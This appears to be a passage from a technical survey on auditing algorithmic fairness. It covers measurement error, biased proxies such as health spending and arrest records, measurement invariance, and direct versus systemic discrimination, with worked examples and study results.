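Here u is the largest difference between precision and recall within a group, and v is the largest difference between the groups in either measure. ε₁ is the most that outcomes can differ between wrongly included and wrongly missed cases, and ε₂ is how far the groups depart from a constant difference. (The published formula has u in the last term, but the proof requires v.) Prost and colleagues simulated a classifier with precision of 0.95 in one group and 0.93 in the other, and recall of 0.90 and 0.91. With ε₁ and ε₂ both at 0.2, the limit is about 0.09, less than half the original 0.2.

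Errors are least likely to cancel between groups where conditional criteria matter most. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others, whatever their group. An auditor's measure correctly marks 90% of creditworthy applicants as creditworthy and wrongly marks 10% of the others, again in both groups. If two-thirds of group a and a quarter of group b are creditworthy, then 95% of the applicants marked as creditworthy in group a actually are, compared with only 75% in group b. Among applicants marked as creditworthy, the lender therefore approves 77% of group a and 65% of group b. This false gap of 12 points arises because the groups differ in J, here creditworthiness, and such a difference is usually the reason for controlling for J.

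Noise in the group variable G is a separate problem. Lenders and auditors often infer race from surnames and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains how this can distort a regression even when most of the inferred labels appear correct. Prost and colleagues find noise in the justified variable J easier to handle because they can separate the effect of the measure's quality from other sources of error.

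### Repeat measurements, latent variables and bounds

The most direct remedy is to test people more than once. If two tests of the same trait have independent errors of equal size, their correlation within a group equals the reliability, r, of a single test. Averaging k such tests raises the reliability to kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. For a test with a reliability of 0.8, two sittings give 0.89 and four give 0.94, which reduces the false gap in the first example from 0.2 to 0.11 and then 0.06. The second score can also be used to remove the gap, because the ratio cov(D, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂) equals var(J) / var(J) = 1, the true slope.

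Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, replicated three classic experiments using data from repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. The results changed substantially when they corrected for measurement error.

Repeat measurements work only if their errors are independent. A candidate who is ill for two weeks may do badly on both tests, and two supervisors who talk to each other may share a mistaken opinion. Shared errors make a test look more reliable than it is. If the true reliability is 0.7 but two tests correlate at 0.8, the correction leaves a false gap of about 0.13.

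The reliability reported by a test's publisher may also be too high for a company's employees. Reliability depends on how much people vary, and employees may be more alike than the public on whom the publisher tried the test. If the variance of ability is half as large among employees and the noise is the same, a reliability of 0.8 falls to 0.67. Correcting with the published figure would then remove only half of the false gap.

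Latent-variable models, also called structural equation models, treat ability as an unobserved variable that influences several recorded ones. They estimate the noise in each record along with the effects of ability and group on pay. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend these models because they can keep false alarms at the intended rate, although they often need surprisingly large samples. The analyst must also specify which records reflect which trait and which errors are related. Goldberger's three cases show that these choices can change the result, since treating a degree as a sign of productivity gives a different estimate of the same employer's bias than treating it as a cause.

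An auditor who can't justify a single value for the test's reliability can report how the gap changes over a plausible range. Suppose that group a leads by 1.3 in pay and 1 in scores, and that the slope is 0.8. The uncorrected gap is 0.5. The corrected gap is zero at a break-even reliability of 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62. If everyone accepts that the reliability is at least 0.7, the corrected gap must be at least 0.16, so noise can't account for all of the gap. In the original example the break-even value was 0.8, so the same range would not settle the direction of the bias.

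Publishing the break-even value lets readers who disagree about the test's reliability draw their own conclusions. With several noisy variables, the auditor has to check combinations of reliabilities across their ranges, because the largest and smallest gaps may not occur at the ends. The resulting bounds account only for uncertainty about the amount of noise, so the true gap may lie outside them if the test systematically scores one group too low.

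## When a measure errs more against one group than another

Error that falls mainly on one group can make an unfair process look fair, while random error can do the reverse. Suppose a college has a pass mark of 70, and two applicants have a true score of 72, the score they would get on a perfect test. The actual test is accurate for group a but takes 5 points off everyone in group b. The applicant from group a gets 72 and passes, while the applicant from group b gets 67 and fails.

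As in the earlier hiring example, an auditor who compares applicants with equal measured scores will find no group difference, because D ⊥ G | W holds. But D ⊥ G | J fails, because applicants with true scores from 70 up to 75 pass if they are in group a but not if they are in group b.

Testing people twice doesn't remove the bias, because the second applicant gets 67 both times. Correcting for reliability doesn't remove it either. Taking the same number of points off everyone in a group leaves the variation within that group unchanged, so the test is as reliable with the bias as without it.

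The college used the same faulty scores as its auditor. The mistake is different if the decision-maker knows people's ability and only the auditor relies on the scores. Take the employer whose pay follows ability, with group a ahead by μ units of ability and receiving a real premium of δ. If the test has a reliability of r and takes s points off group b, the auditor's regression gives

measured gap = δ + (1 − r) × μ − r × s.

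If the groups are equally able, the reliability is 0.8 and the penalty is 5 points, the last term is −4. A fair employer therefore appears to favour group b by 4 units, and an employer who underpays group b by 4 units appears fair.

### Checking a record against its construct

Social scientists have long had ways to check whether a record measures its construct, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies them to computer systems that score people. A measure has construct reliability if it gives similar results when nothing about the person has changed. One program rated American teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with more than 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the ratings look unreliable. But the college's test could be perfectly reliable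 and still be wrong by 5 points for everyone in group b.

That is a failure of construct validity, which concerns whether the measurements mean what people take them to mean. (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, draws the same line: random errors are a matter of reliability and systematic errors a matter of validity.) Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. One is the consequences of using the measure, and these are the other six:

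| Aspect | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's rating that jumps from 6 to 96 doesn't |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Another teacher got a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
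| Discriminant | Is it picking up a different construct? | A measure of social status shouldn't match sex perfectly |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? | Measured height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what we know about the construct? | People with low measured social status should tend to have worse health |

An auditor has to run these checks within each group as well as overall. On dating websites, for example, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. Stated heights would probably still predict weight fairly well, even though they exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

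Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they don't share a fault. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement would hide the problem with using arrests to measure reoffending.

### Measurement invariance and unequal error rates

Psychometricians call a test measurement invariant if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

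W ⊥ G | J.

If scores depend linearly on ability, W = τ + λJ + noise, the groups must share the same intercept τ, slope λ and amount of noise. The college's test has a lower τ for group b. If a test had a lower λ for group b instead, it would underrate the group's most able members the most.

The college's auditor needed this condition. If the college decides by scores alone and the test is invariant, equally able people have the same chance of passing. But the college can still reject capable people more often in one group than in another, as happened with the raw scores in the comparison with Kelley's estimates. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) prove in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that error rates are generally unequal when the groups differ in ability.

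They give an example in which everyone with an ability above 0 is suitable, and the pass mark is also 0. In one group, 80% of the suitable people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In the other group, these shares are reversed. Noise makes a person with an ability of 1 fail 16% of the time and a person with an ability of 2 fail 2% of the time, whatever their group. The test rejects 13% of the suitable people in the first group and only 5% in the second, because more of those in the first group are close to the pass mark.

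In simulations with a difference of one standard deviation between the groups, suitable members of the lower-scoring group were accepted 5 to 10 percentage points less often than suitable members of the other group. With the less reliable tests, the share of accepted people who were suitable differed between the groups by as much as 20 points. Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later found in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* that some of the original inequalities were reversed when one group varied more than the other. The main conflict remained after the correction, and they extended the result to many distributions besides the bell curve.

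Unequal error rates therefore don't show that a test is biased. A test with equal error rates has also probably treated equally able people differently if the groups differ in ability and one pass mark applies to everyone. Borsboom and colleagues suggest adding questions that are most informative near the pass mark, where most mistakes happen. This would narrow the gap in error rates without using different pass marks for different groups.

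### Health-care spending as a record of need

The 5-point penalty was hypothetical, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured a real bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program in this study predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race, and the prediction served as a measure of need.

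The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The program predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who accepted cost as the measure of need would have found little wrong with the program.

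Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures showed the same pattern. This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when they have insurance, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them.

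The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new programs on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

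| Outcome predicted | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each program was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two outcomes, so ordinary accuracy measures did little to reveal the difference in racial make-up.

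Human review didn't correct much of the bias. Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

A health system that wants to save money could argue that future cost is the justified variable, which would make the program fair by its own standard. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the program was partly meant to cut costs. But avoidable costs would suit even that aim better than total costs, because these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending.

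The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the predicted outcome to a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better measure for a future version.

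### Arrests as a record of offences

The bias in arrest records is harder to measure because no laboratory test can show whether someone committed a crime. The bias also seems to vary by crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

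They ask how much hidden crime could change the findings about COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 23% of white defendants who weren't rearrested had high scores, and 48% of those who were rearrested had low scores. The first error rate was higher for Black defendants, and the second was lower. A common view is that these differences exist only because Black defendants were rearrested more often. If both races actually reoffended equally often but the police missed more of the white offenders, about 12% of all white defendants would have had to reoffend without being caught.

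Even then, the two differences can't both shrink. Reclassifying the hidden offenders would raise the white rate of the first error only if fewer than 23% of them had high scores, and would lower the white rate of the second only if more than 52% did. Under most assumptions about who the hidden offenders were, the differences would be larger than those ProPublica reported. The calculation assumes no false arrests and that the police caught every Black reoffender. Both assumptions are unrealistic, though the method still works without the second.

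Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a better record, since the police have less choice about whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with police reports of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both Black or white. The police arrested white offenders more often than Black ones:

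| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from where the assaults happened. In Memphis, where 89% of offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of offenders were Black, 54% did. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

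That may clear the Memphis police of treating the races differently, but it doesn't make arrests a good record of violence across Tennessee. About half of the state's reported simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, so statewide arrest figures would understate their offending relative to that of white offenders. The same record might be adequate for comparing people within Memphis. Whether a measure is biased therefore depends on which people an auditor compares.

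Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving minor violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out crimes that nobody reported, mostly count Hispanic people as white, and may be incomplete where a police agency didn't submit incidents that ended without an arrest.

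### Which criteria survive biased data

When people doubt a record, they often respond by enforcing a fairness criterion, but the criterion may rely on the same record. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study a firm that learns from past data how applicants' scores relate to being qualified. The firm then sets a cut-off for each group that maximises profit while meeting a chosen criterion. They apply these cut-offs to accurate data and check whether the criterion still holds. They consider the two halves of separation, which are equal acceptance rates across groups for qualified people and equal rates across groups for unqualified people.

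| Error in the past data | Statistical parity | Equal rates among the qualified | Equal rates among the unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group appear as unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group appear as qualified | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Scores make the disadvantaged group look less qualified | Generally fails | Holds only if the scores of qualified people are correct | Holds only if the scores of unqualified people are correct |

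To see why the first row comes out this way, suppose group b has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, and the firm accepts 80 of the qualified people and 20 of the unqualified. Now suppose 20 of the qualified people, chosen at random, are mislabelled as unqualified. The firm has accepted 64 of the 80 people still labelled qualified, which is 80% as before. But it has also accepted 36 of the 120 labelled unqualified, so the acceptance rate for unqualified people appears to be 30% when it is really 20%. A firm that equalised this rate across groups would be too strict with group b. Statistical parity is unaffected because it doesn't use the labels.

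The result for qualified people assumes that they were mislabelled at random. If past assessors recognised only the most obviously qualified members of group b, the 80 labelled as qualified would be unusually strong, and their acceptance rate would be higher than the rate for all qualified members of the group.

The third row is consistent with the earlier hiring example, in which equal rates fully corrected a test that took 20 points off one group, because the two cases use scores differently. The employer in that example hired the top 40 from each group on the same faulty scores, so the rates had to be equal. Liao and Naghizadeh's firm sets its cut-offs using faulty scores and then applies them to correct scores. A firm that repairs its test without resetting its cut-offs could therefore lose the equal rates it had before.

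A firm can make bad decisions even when its criterion survives. In the first row, the firm raises its cut-offs for both groups, so it turns away qualified people in each and loses money. But having no criterion can be worse. In an experiment based on American credit scores, even fairly mild mislabelling led a firm with no fairness criterion to reject every Black applicant, while firms with any of the criteria continued to lend to some. On two other datasets, models with a fairness criterion were sometimes more accurate on correct data than the model without one.

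### Estimating the construct from several records

A researcher can combine several imperfect records of health in a latent-variable model instead of choosing the best single one. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues tried this in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), using the artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which is modelled on the confidential patient records.

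The researchers built a score from predicted costs and adjusted it for race, so that patients who differed only in race received the same score. Black patients were still sicker than white patients at equal scores, although the difference was a little smaller. The researchers then fitted a model in which health influences eight records, including costs, chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar. When they predicted this estimate of health instead of costs, again adjusting for race, most of the difference disappeared. Part of the improvement follows from the method, because chronic conditions were one of the records the model used to define health.

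The model can also test whether a record differs between equally healthy people in different groups. Boeschoten and colleagues estimate that costs were 21.9% higher for white patients than for equally healthy Black patients, plus or minus about 3 points. Avoidable costs differed by only about 5%, which supports the suggestion that they are a fairer measure. The number of chronic conditions also differed considerably. The paper's text and table give opposite directions for these differences, but the text's version fits the original finding about costs.

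A latent-variable model has to assume that at least one measure is unbiased, or that the biases cancel out. Suppose group b scores 5 points lower than group a on one test, 5 on another and 10 on a third. These three differences are not enough to determine four unknowns, the bias of each test and the real difference in ability. Group b might be 5 points less able, with only the third test biased, or the groups might be equally able, with all three tests biased against group b. Similarly, if every record of health depended on seeing a doctor, patients who rarely saw one would look healthy on all of them, and the model would estimate that they were healthy even if they were not.

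### What can reveal the bias

With a single record, the college can't tell whether group b is 5 points less able or its test scores are 5 points too low. Collecting more scores of the same kind would only measure the 5-point gap more precisely. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) makes a similar point about methods for deciding which extra labels to collect. Many of these methods assume that errors are random, which rules out prejudices shared by the people assigning the labels.

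An independent measure supplies the missing information, as laboratory results did in the health study. It can be noisy, as long as its errors don't fall on the same group. The college could choose applicants at random from each group and give them a long, careful assessment. If the assessment agrees with the test on average in group a but is 5 points higher in group b, the test is biased against group b by 5 points. When individual differences between the two measures have a standard deviation of 10, assessing 100 people from each group gives a margin of error of about 3 points, which is enough to detect the bias. With 25 from each group, the margin is about 5.5 points, and the college could easily miss it. Such an audit would also be a good way to estimate α, the fraction of a recorded gap that is real.

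Random selection matters because, as Liao and Naghizadeh point out, a firm that rejects a qualified applicant never finds out it made a mistake. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, and some of the borrowers may end up worse off. A court that released high-risk defendants at random could endanger other people, which is much more serious.

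### When the suspected bias doesn't appear

Studies have typically found that minority students do worse at university than majority students with the same admission test scores, as Borsboom and colleagues report from a literature that includes a 1994 review by Sackett and Wilk. Critics who suspect that the tests underrate minority students would expect the opposite. Some researchers concluded that the tests favour minorities. The violent-crime data were similarly evidence against the suspicion that the police arrest Black offenders more readily.

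The test results are real evidence against a large bias, but they don't show that there is none. Noise alone would produce the same pattern, as Kelley's formula implies. Suppose university performance depends on ability in the same way for both groups. At equal scores, the lower-scoring group should then fall short by

(1 − r) × recorded gap in scores − s,

where s is again the number of points that the test takes off the group. With a recorded gap of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, an unbiased test would leave the group 2 points short. If researchers found a shortfall of half a point, the test would still be taking 1.5 points off. A penalty of 5 points would make the group do better than its scores predict by 3 points, which is the opposite of what the studies typically found.

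Under a widely used definition that T. Anne Cleary proposed in 1968, a test is unbiased if equal scores predict equal performance in every group. In this example, the test would meet that definition only if it lowered the lower-scoring group's scores by exactly 2 points. Borsboom and colleagues therefore prefer to define an unbiased test as one that has measurement invariance.

The calculation also relies on university performance reflecting ability fairly. If lecturers mark minority students down, or if worry about confirming a stereotype makes these students do worse, their lower performance could hide a bias in the admission test. But the college shouldn't assume a bias without evidence. If it adds 5 points to every score in group b and the test was accurate, it will admit people from that group with true scores of 65 to 70 while turning away equally able people from group a.

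## When a justified variable is itself the product of injustice

Suppose the college checks its test and finds nothing wrong with it. Members of group b really are 5 points less well prepared on average, because for years the city spent less on their schools. Equally prepared applicants have the same chance of a place, so D ⊥ G | J holds, and better records would change nothing. But the applicants from group b can object that the bad schools have harmed them twice, first by leaving them less prepared and then by lowering their chance of a place.

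The same objection applies to a short work history if earlier employers turned the applicant away unfairly, to a long criminal record if the police watched one neighbourhood more closely than another, and to years out of work if women had to do most of the childcare. Hertweck and colleagues called such influences "unjust life's bias". People disagree about whether a trait with this kind of history can still justify a difference, partly because they disagree about what counts as discrimination.

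### Direct and systemic discrimination

Economists usually look for discrimination by comparing people whose applications differ only in group membership. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) call the discrimination found this way direct. They also describe discrimination that affects decisions through characteristics other than group membership. An employer who ignores race but requires experience can pass on the discrimination of earlier employers who denied Black applicants the chance to gain it.

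Let W be everything the employer sees apart from a person's group, and let D_a(w) and D_b(w) be the employer's decisions about members of groups a and b with the record w. There is direct discrimination if

D_a(w) ≠ D_b(w) for some record w.

Total discrimination compares people who have the same "reference qualification", a starting point that the researcher chooses. It does the work of J:

total = E(D | J = j, G = a) − E(D | J = j, G = b).

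Systemic discrimination is what would remain if the employer judged everybody by the rule it uses for group a:

systemic = E(D_a(W) | J = j, G = a) − E(D_a(W) | J = j, G = b).

The rest of the total is direct discrimination, averaged over the records of group b.

For example, suppose two groups are equally able, but 70% of group a and 50% of group b have experience, because earlier employers favoured group a. A new employer hires 80% of experienced applicants and 40% of the others, whatever their group. It therefore hires 68% of group a and 60% of group b. With ability as J, total discrimination is 8 points, and all of it is systemic. If the employer also hired members of group b 10 points less often at each level of experience, the total would be 18 points, 10 of them direct.

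An auditor who controlled for experience would find no discrimination in the first case and 10 points of discrimination in the second. The diploma rule in Griggs v. Duke Power was like the first case.

### Where the comparison starts

The amount of systemic discrimination depends on the choice of J. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), a draft of the same article, illustrates this with an imaginary clinic. A nurse asks patients about cancer in their family and writes up the answers, and a physician reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend a screening test. Three economists study the physician's recommendations:

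| Held equal | Recommendations for white patients, compared with Black patients |
|---|---|
| The file and the conversation with the physician | Somewhat less frequent |
| What the patient tells the nurse and the physician | Slightly more frequent |
| Whether the patient has cancer | Much more frequent |

The results differ because the nurses describe white patients' family histories in more serious language. The physician partly corrects for this, so an economist who compares patients with identical files finds discrimination against white patients. Black patients' families had less contact with doctors, so Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer. This makes the third gap the largest.

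Each of the three economists is right about their own comparison. But an audit that controls only for what is in the patient's file would count the physician's correction as a fault, although Black patients would do even worse without it.

If J is everything the physician sees, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If J is the same for everyone, total discrimination is the whole gap between the groups, as in statistical parity. Between these extremes, the researcher has to decide how far back to look. Using ability at 18 as J leaves out whatever happened at school, while starting at birth includes it. Bohren and colleagues leave open whether to count choices that people make under social pressure, such as a woman's choice of a job with flexible hours.

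The method can't show whether a difference that existed before the starting point was unjust. If one group were physically stronger for innate reasons, a researcher who left strength out of J would misreport that difference as discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes the systemic part as discrimination at earlier stages of life or in other spheres, so a researcher who calls a difference systemic has to show that discrimination occurred there.

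Bohren and colleagues also distinguish two ways earlier discrimination can affect a later decision. The effect is informational when equally productive people end up with different records, which is the measurement bias described in the previous section. The effect is technological when people end up with different productivity, for example because an employer trained only some of them. An employer who knows about an informational effect can sometimes correct for it, but a technological effect leaves no error to correct because the record is accurate.

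### Two rounds of hiring

In an ordinary audit study, researchers send out applications that differ only in the name. An iterated audit also measures how the result of one decision affects the next. Bohren and colleagues ran an iterated audit of American car businesses, using fictitious applicants with names typical of either white or Black people. Some applicants had no experience, and others had held one similar job in the same area. The analysis covers 1,001 observations.

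Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with white names and 13.2% of those with Black names received a callback. Among applicants with experience, the rates were 31% and 27%. Experience therefore helped Black applicants much more than white applicants, but Black applicants were less likely to get the first job that would provide it.

How much this matters depends on the number of jobs available. Few people of either race get a first job if the town has only one employer, while nearly everyone does if it has hundreds. The researchers counted local vacancies, finding a median of 8, and surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that about 55% of calls to inexperienced applicants and 71% of calls to experienced ones led to an offer.

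To combine these figures roughly, suppose that everyone applies for eight jobs in each round and that each application succeeds or fails independently.

| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a first job | 70% | 45% |
| Finds a job in the second round, with experience | 86% | 82% |
| Finds a job in the second round, without experience | 70% | 45% |
| Finds a job in the second round, overall | 82% | 62% |

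The gap in the second round is 20 points. It would have been about 9 points smaller if Black applicants had gained experience as often as white applicants and second-round firms had behaved as before. Bohren and colleagues similarly find that measuring only direct discrimination misses nearly half of total discrimination at the median number of vacancies. But if we value experience by how much it helps white applicants, the systemic part of the gap is only 4 points rather than 9. The split depends on the order of the calculation, much as the explained part of an admissions gap depended on the reference rate. For someone deciding whether to intervene in first-round hiring, 9 points is the relevant figure because it estimates how much the intervention would narrow the second-round gap.

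The size of these gaps doesn't carry over to other industries, because the researchers chose car businesses, where an earlier study had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. The experiment also doesn't show whether a year's work makes people better at the job or only makes them look better. If it does make them better at the job, a second employer who asks for experience is using an accurate and relevant J that other employers' discrimination has distributed unfairly.

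### Recommendation letters

The other experiment concerned women applying for jobs in science and technology. Two letters can differ in too many ways to list, so the researchers had a language model write letters for identical CVs with men's and women's names, and used the letters whole. They then created three sets of applications: men with letters written for men, women with the same letters (apart from names and pronouns), and women with letters written for women.

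The researchers asked 296 hiring managers to rate four candidates each. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because their ratings determined which real job-seekers the researchers would suggest to them. Women with letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than the men on the likelihood of progressing, and 0.31 lower on the expected wage. Nearly all of this gap came from the letters. When women had the men's letters, the differences were small and statistically insignificant, and the wage difference slightly favoured women.

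Controlling for how often the letters mentioned qualities such as ability and leadership removed almost none of the gap. An auditor who had measured only those mentions might have concluded that the letters didn't matter and blamed the managers.

Real referees may write differently from a language model, but *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the academic job market, where letters for women stress ability less and hard work more. The language-model experiment is also a case of informational discrimination. The women were as well qualified as the men, but their letters understated this, so a better record would solve the problem.

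Telling managers about past discrimination may do little to make them correct for it. In an earlier version of the research, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) gave managers CVs on which Black applicants had less experience, and explained that discrimination in entry-level hiring had caused the difference. The managers still rated these applicants about 0.2 standard deviations lower than white applicants, though they rated Black and white applicants with equal experience almost the same. In a separate laboratory task, participants knew exactly how a signal was biased and earned money for correcting it. Those who saw the signal directly corrected only part of the bias, and those who saw it through someone else's assessment made no significant correction.

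### The dispute over a test taken before work

The best-known dispute about how far back to look concerns the wages of Black and white Americans. In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, Neal and Johnson (1996) objected to the usual practice of controlling for occupation, experience and college education, since discrimination at work could affect all three. To measure skill just before people started work, they used a national survey whose young participants had taken the American armed forces' screening test in 1980. They selected those who were 18 or younger when they took the test and compared their wages in 1990 and 1991, when the participants were in their late twenties.

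| Black wages relative to white wages | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, except for age | 22% lower | 17% lower |
| Equal years of schooling | 18% lower | 14% lower |
| Equal test scores | 7% lower | 4% higher |

The sample had 1,593 men and 1,446 women, including Hispanic participants. The 4% advantage for Black women is too small to distinguish from zero. It may also be misleading, because the data include only employed women, and the Black women who worked may have been unusually skilled. For men, the test score accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gap.

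Some readers will take this as evidence against discrimination by employers. Lang and Manove note that discrimination at work can't have affected the scores directly, because the test came first. If employers had paid Black men much less than equally skilled white men, a large pay gap should have remained between men with equal scores. Noise in the test would tend to exaggerate the remaining gap, so the true gap might be below 7%.

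Another reader will ask why the average Black teenager scored about a standard deviation lower than the average white one. Neal and Johnson attribute about a third of that difference to family circumstances that made it harder for parents to invest in their children's skills, and some of the rest to schools. They found some evidence of discrimination by employers but concluded that most of the disadvantage came from obstacles in childhood, so their result is compatible with a great deal of injustice. The two readers can agree on every number in the table because they differ over J, which the first takes to be skill at 18 and the second takes to be a starting point near birth.

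The American South in 1940 shows why the second reading is reasonable. Using data on local school quality, Carruthers and Wanamaker (2016) found in *Separate and Unequal in the Labor Market* that skills and education were the main factor in the racial wage gap. But the South segregated its schools and kept most Black people from voting, so nobody would say the gap was fair because schooling explained it.

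### What later work found

The line between what happens before and after someone enters the labour market is not entirely clear. In *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003) call the choice of what to count as "premarket" considerably arbitrary. Participants who had completed more school before the test scored higher. After adjusting for schooling, the researchers found that test scores explained only about half of the wage gap for Black men, but they think this adjustment probably goes too far because much of the skill gap appears early in life.

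Discrimination by employers could lower people's test scores before they start work. If children expect employers to underpay them, they have less reason to study. Bohren and colleagues produced this effect in a laboratory. Participants who knew that one company would underpay their group put in less effort, so a second company that treated everyone alike also paid them less.

Carneiro and colleagues doubt that children's expectations explain much of the real gap. Differences in measured ability often appear by the age of one or two. At five or six, Black boys on average ranked nearly 18 percentile points lower than white boys in mathematics, and by 13 or 14 the average difference between Black and white children was more than 22 points. The groups overlap a good deal, and many Black children scored above the white average. Parents' expectations could still matter, but the evidence suggests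 that much of the cause lies in early childhood. Carneiro and colleagues would therefore put more effort into helping families with young children than into further workplace civil rights and affirmative action policies.

That advice would be premature if employers still discriminated in ways that wage data don't show. Nunley, Seals and Wang (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job ads for new graduates. For management jobs, callbacks were 28% to 43% lower for Black men and some other groups. Erik Hurst and colleagues attribute about half of the racial gap in jobs that require analytical thinking to skills and about half to discrimination, according to the Chicago Booth Review's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination*.

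A large gap in callbacks can coexist with a small gap in wages at equal skill. In another large audit, Kline, Rose and Walters identified 23 companies that discriminate against Black applicants, and found that this discrimination is concentrated in a limited set of large employers. (They call it "systemic" because it runs through a company's hiring, but Bohren and colleagues use the word differently.) If other employers treat applicants fairly, Black workers may find similar pay elsewhere after a longer search, so the wage gap would understate the harm discrimination does to them.

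### The duty not to compound injustice

None of this evidence shows whether an employer may rely on a skill that some applicants had no fair chance to acquire. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that we have a duty not to compound injustice. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), explains roughly that people compound an injustice when they use facts it produced as a reason to disadvantage its victims further. Suppose women take longer parental leave than men because of unjust pressure to look after children. An employer who prefers men for that reason compounds the injustice, even if the statistics are correct.

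The duty not to compound injustice lets us distinguish the prenatal therapy from the loans to women, which the rule requiring equal rates could not do. The doctors don't compound the injustice, because they use its product to help its victims, but a bank that refuses women loans because of their unfair childcare duties does.

If the duty were absolute, a hospital would have to ignore an applicant's lack of surgical training when unjust schooling had kept that applicant out of medical school. The duty is more plausible as one reason among several, and a patient's safety can easily outweigh it.

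Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Hellman's duty exists even in this weaker form. He suggests that most of the same cases fall under a different duty, the duty not to make people worse off if they are already unjustly badly off. Some cases fall under only one of the two duties. An owner who closes a factory because demand has fallen may make unjustly poor workers even poorer, but isn't using any product of injustice as a reason. If the victim of an old injustice has since become rich, refusing that person a job could compound the injustice, even though the person is no longer unjustly badly off. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go will prefer Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, while someone who cares about the reasons behind a decision will prefer Hellman's.

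Ben Eidelson, at the same workshop, doubts the duty for different reasons and is more concerned with future effects. If a society distributes merit unjustly, a procedure that identifies merit accurately will reflect that injustice and may extend it. A less accurate or more random procedure would do this less, so the problem grows as predictions improve. His main concern is that such procedures can sustain patterns that undermine equal status and opportunity, whether or not they wrong the person turned down.

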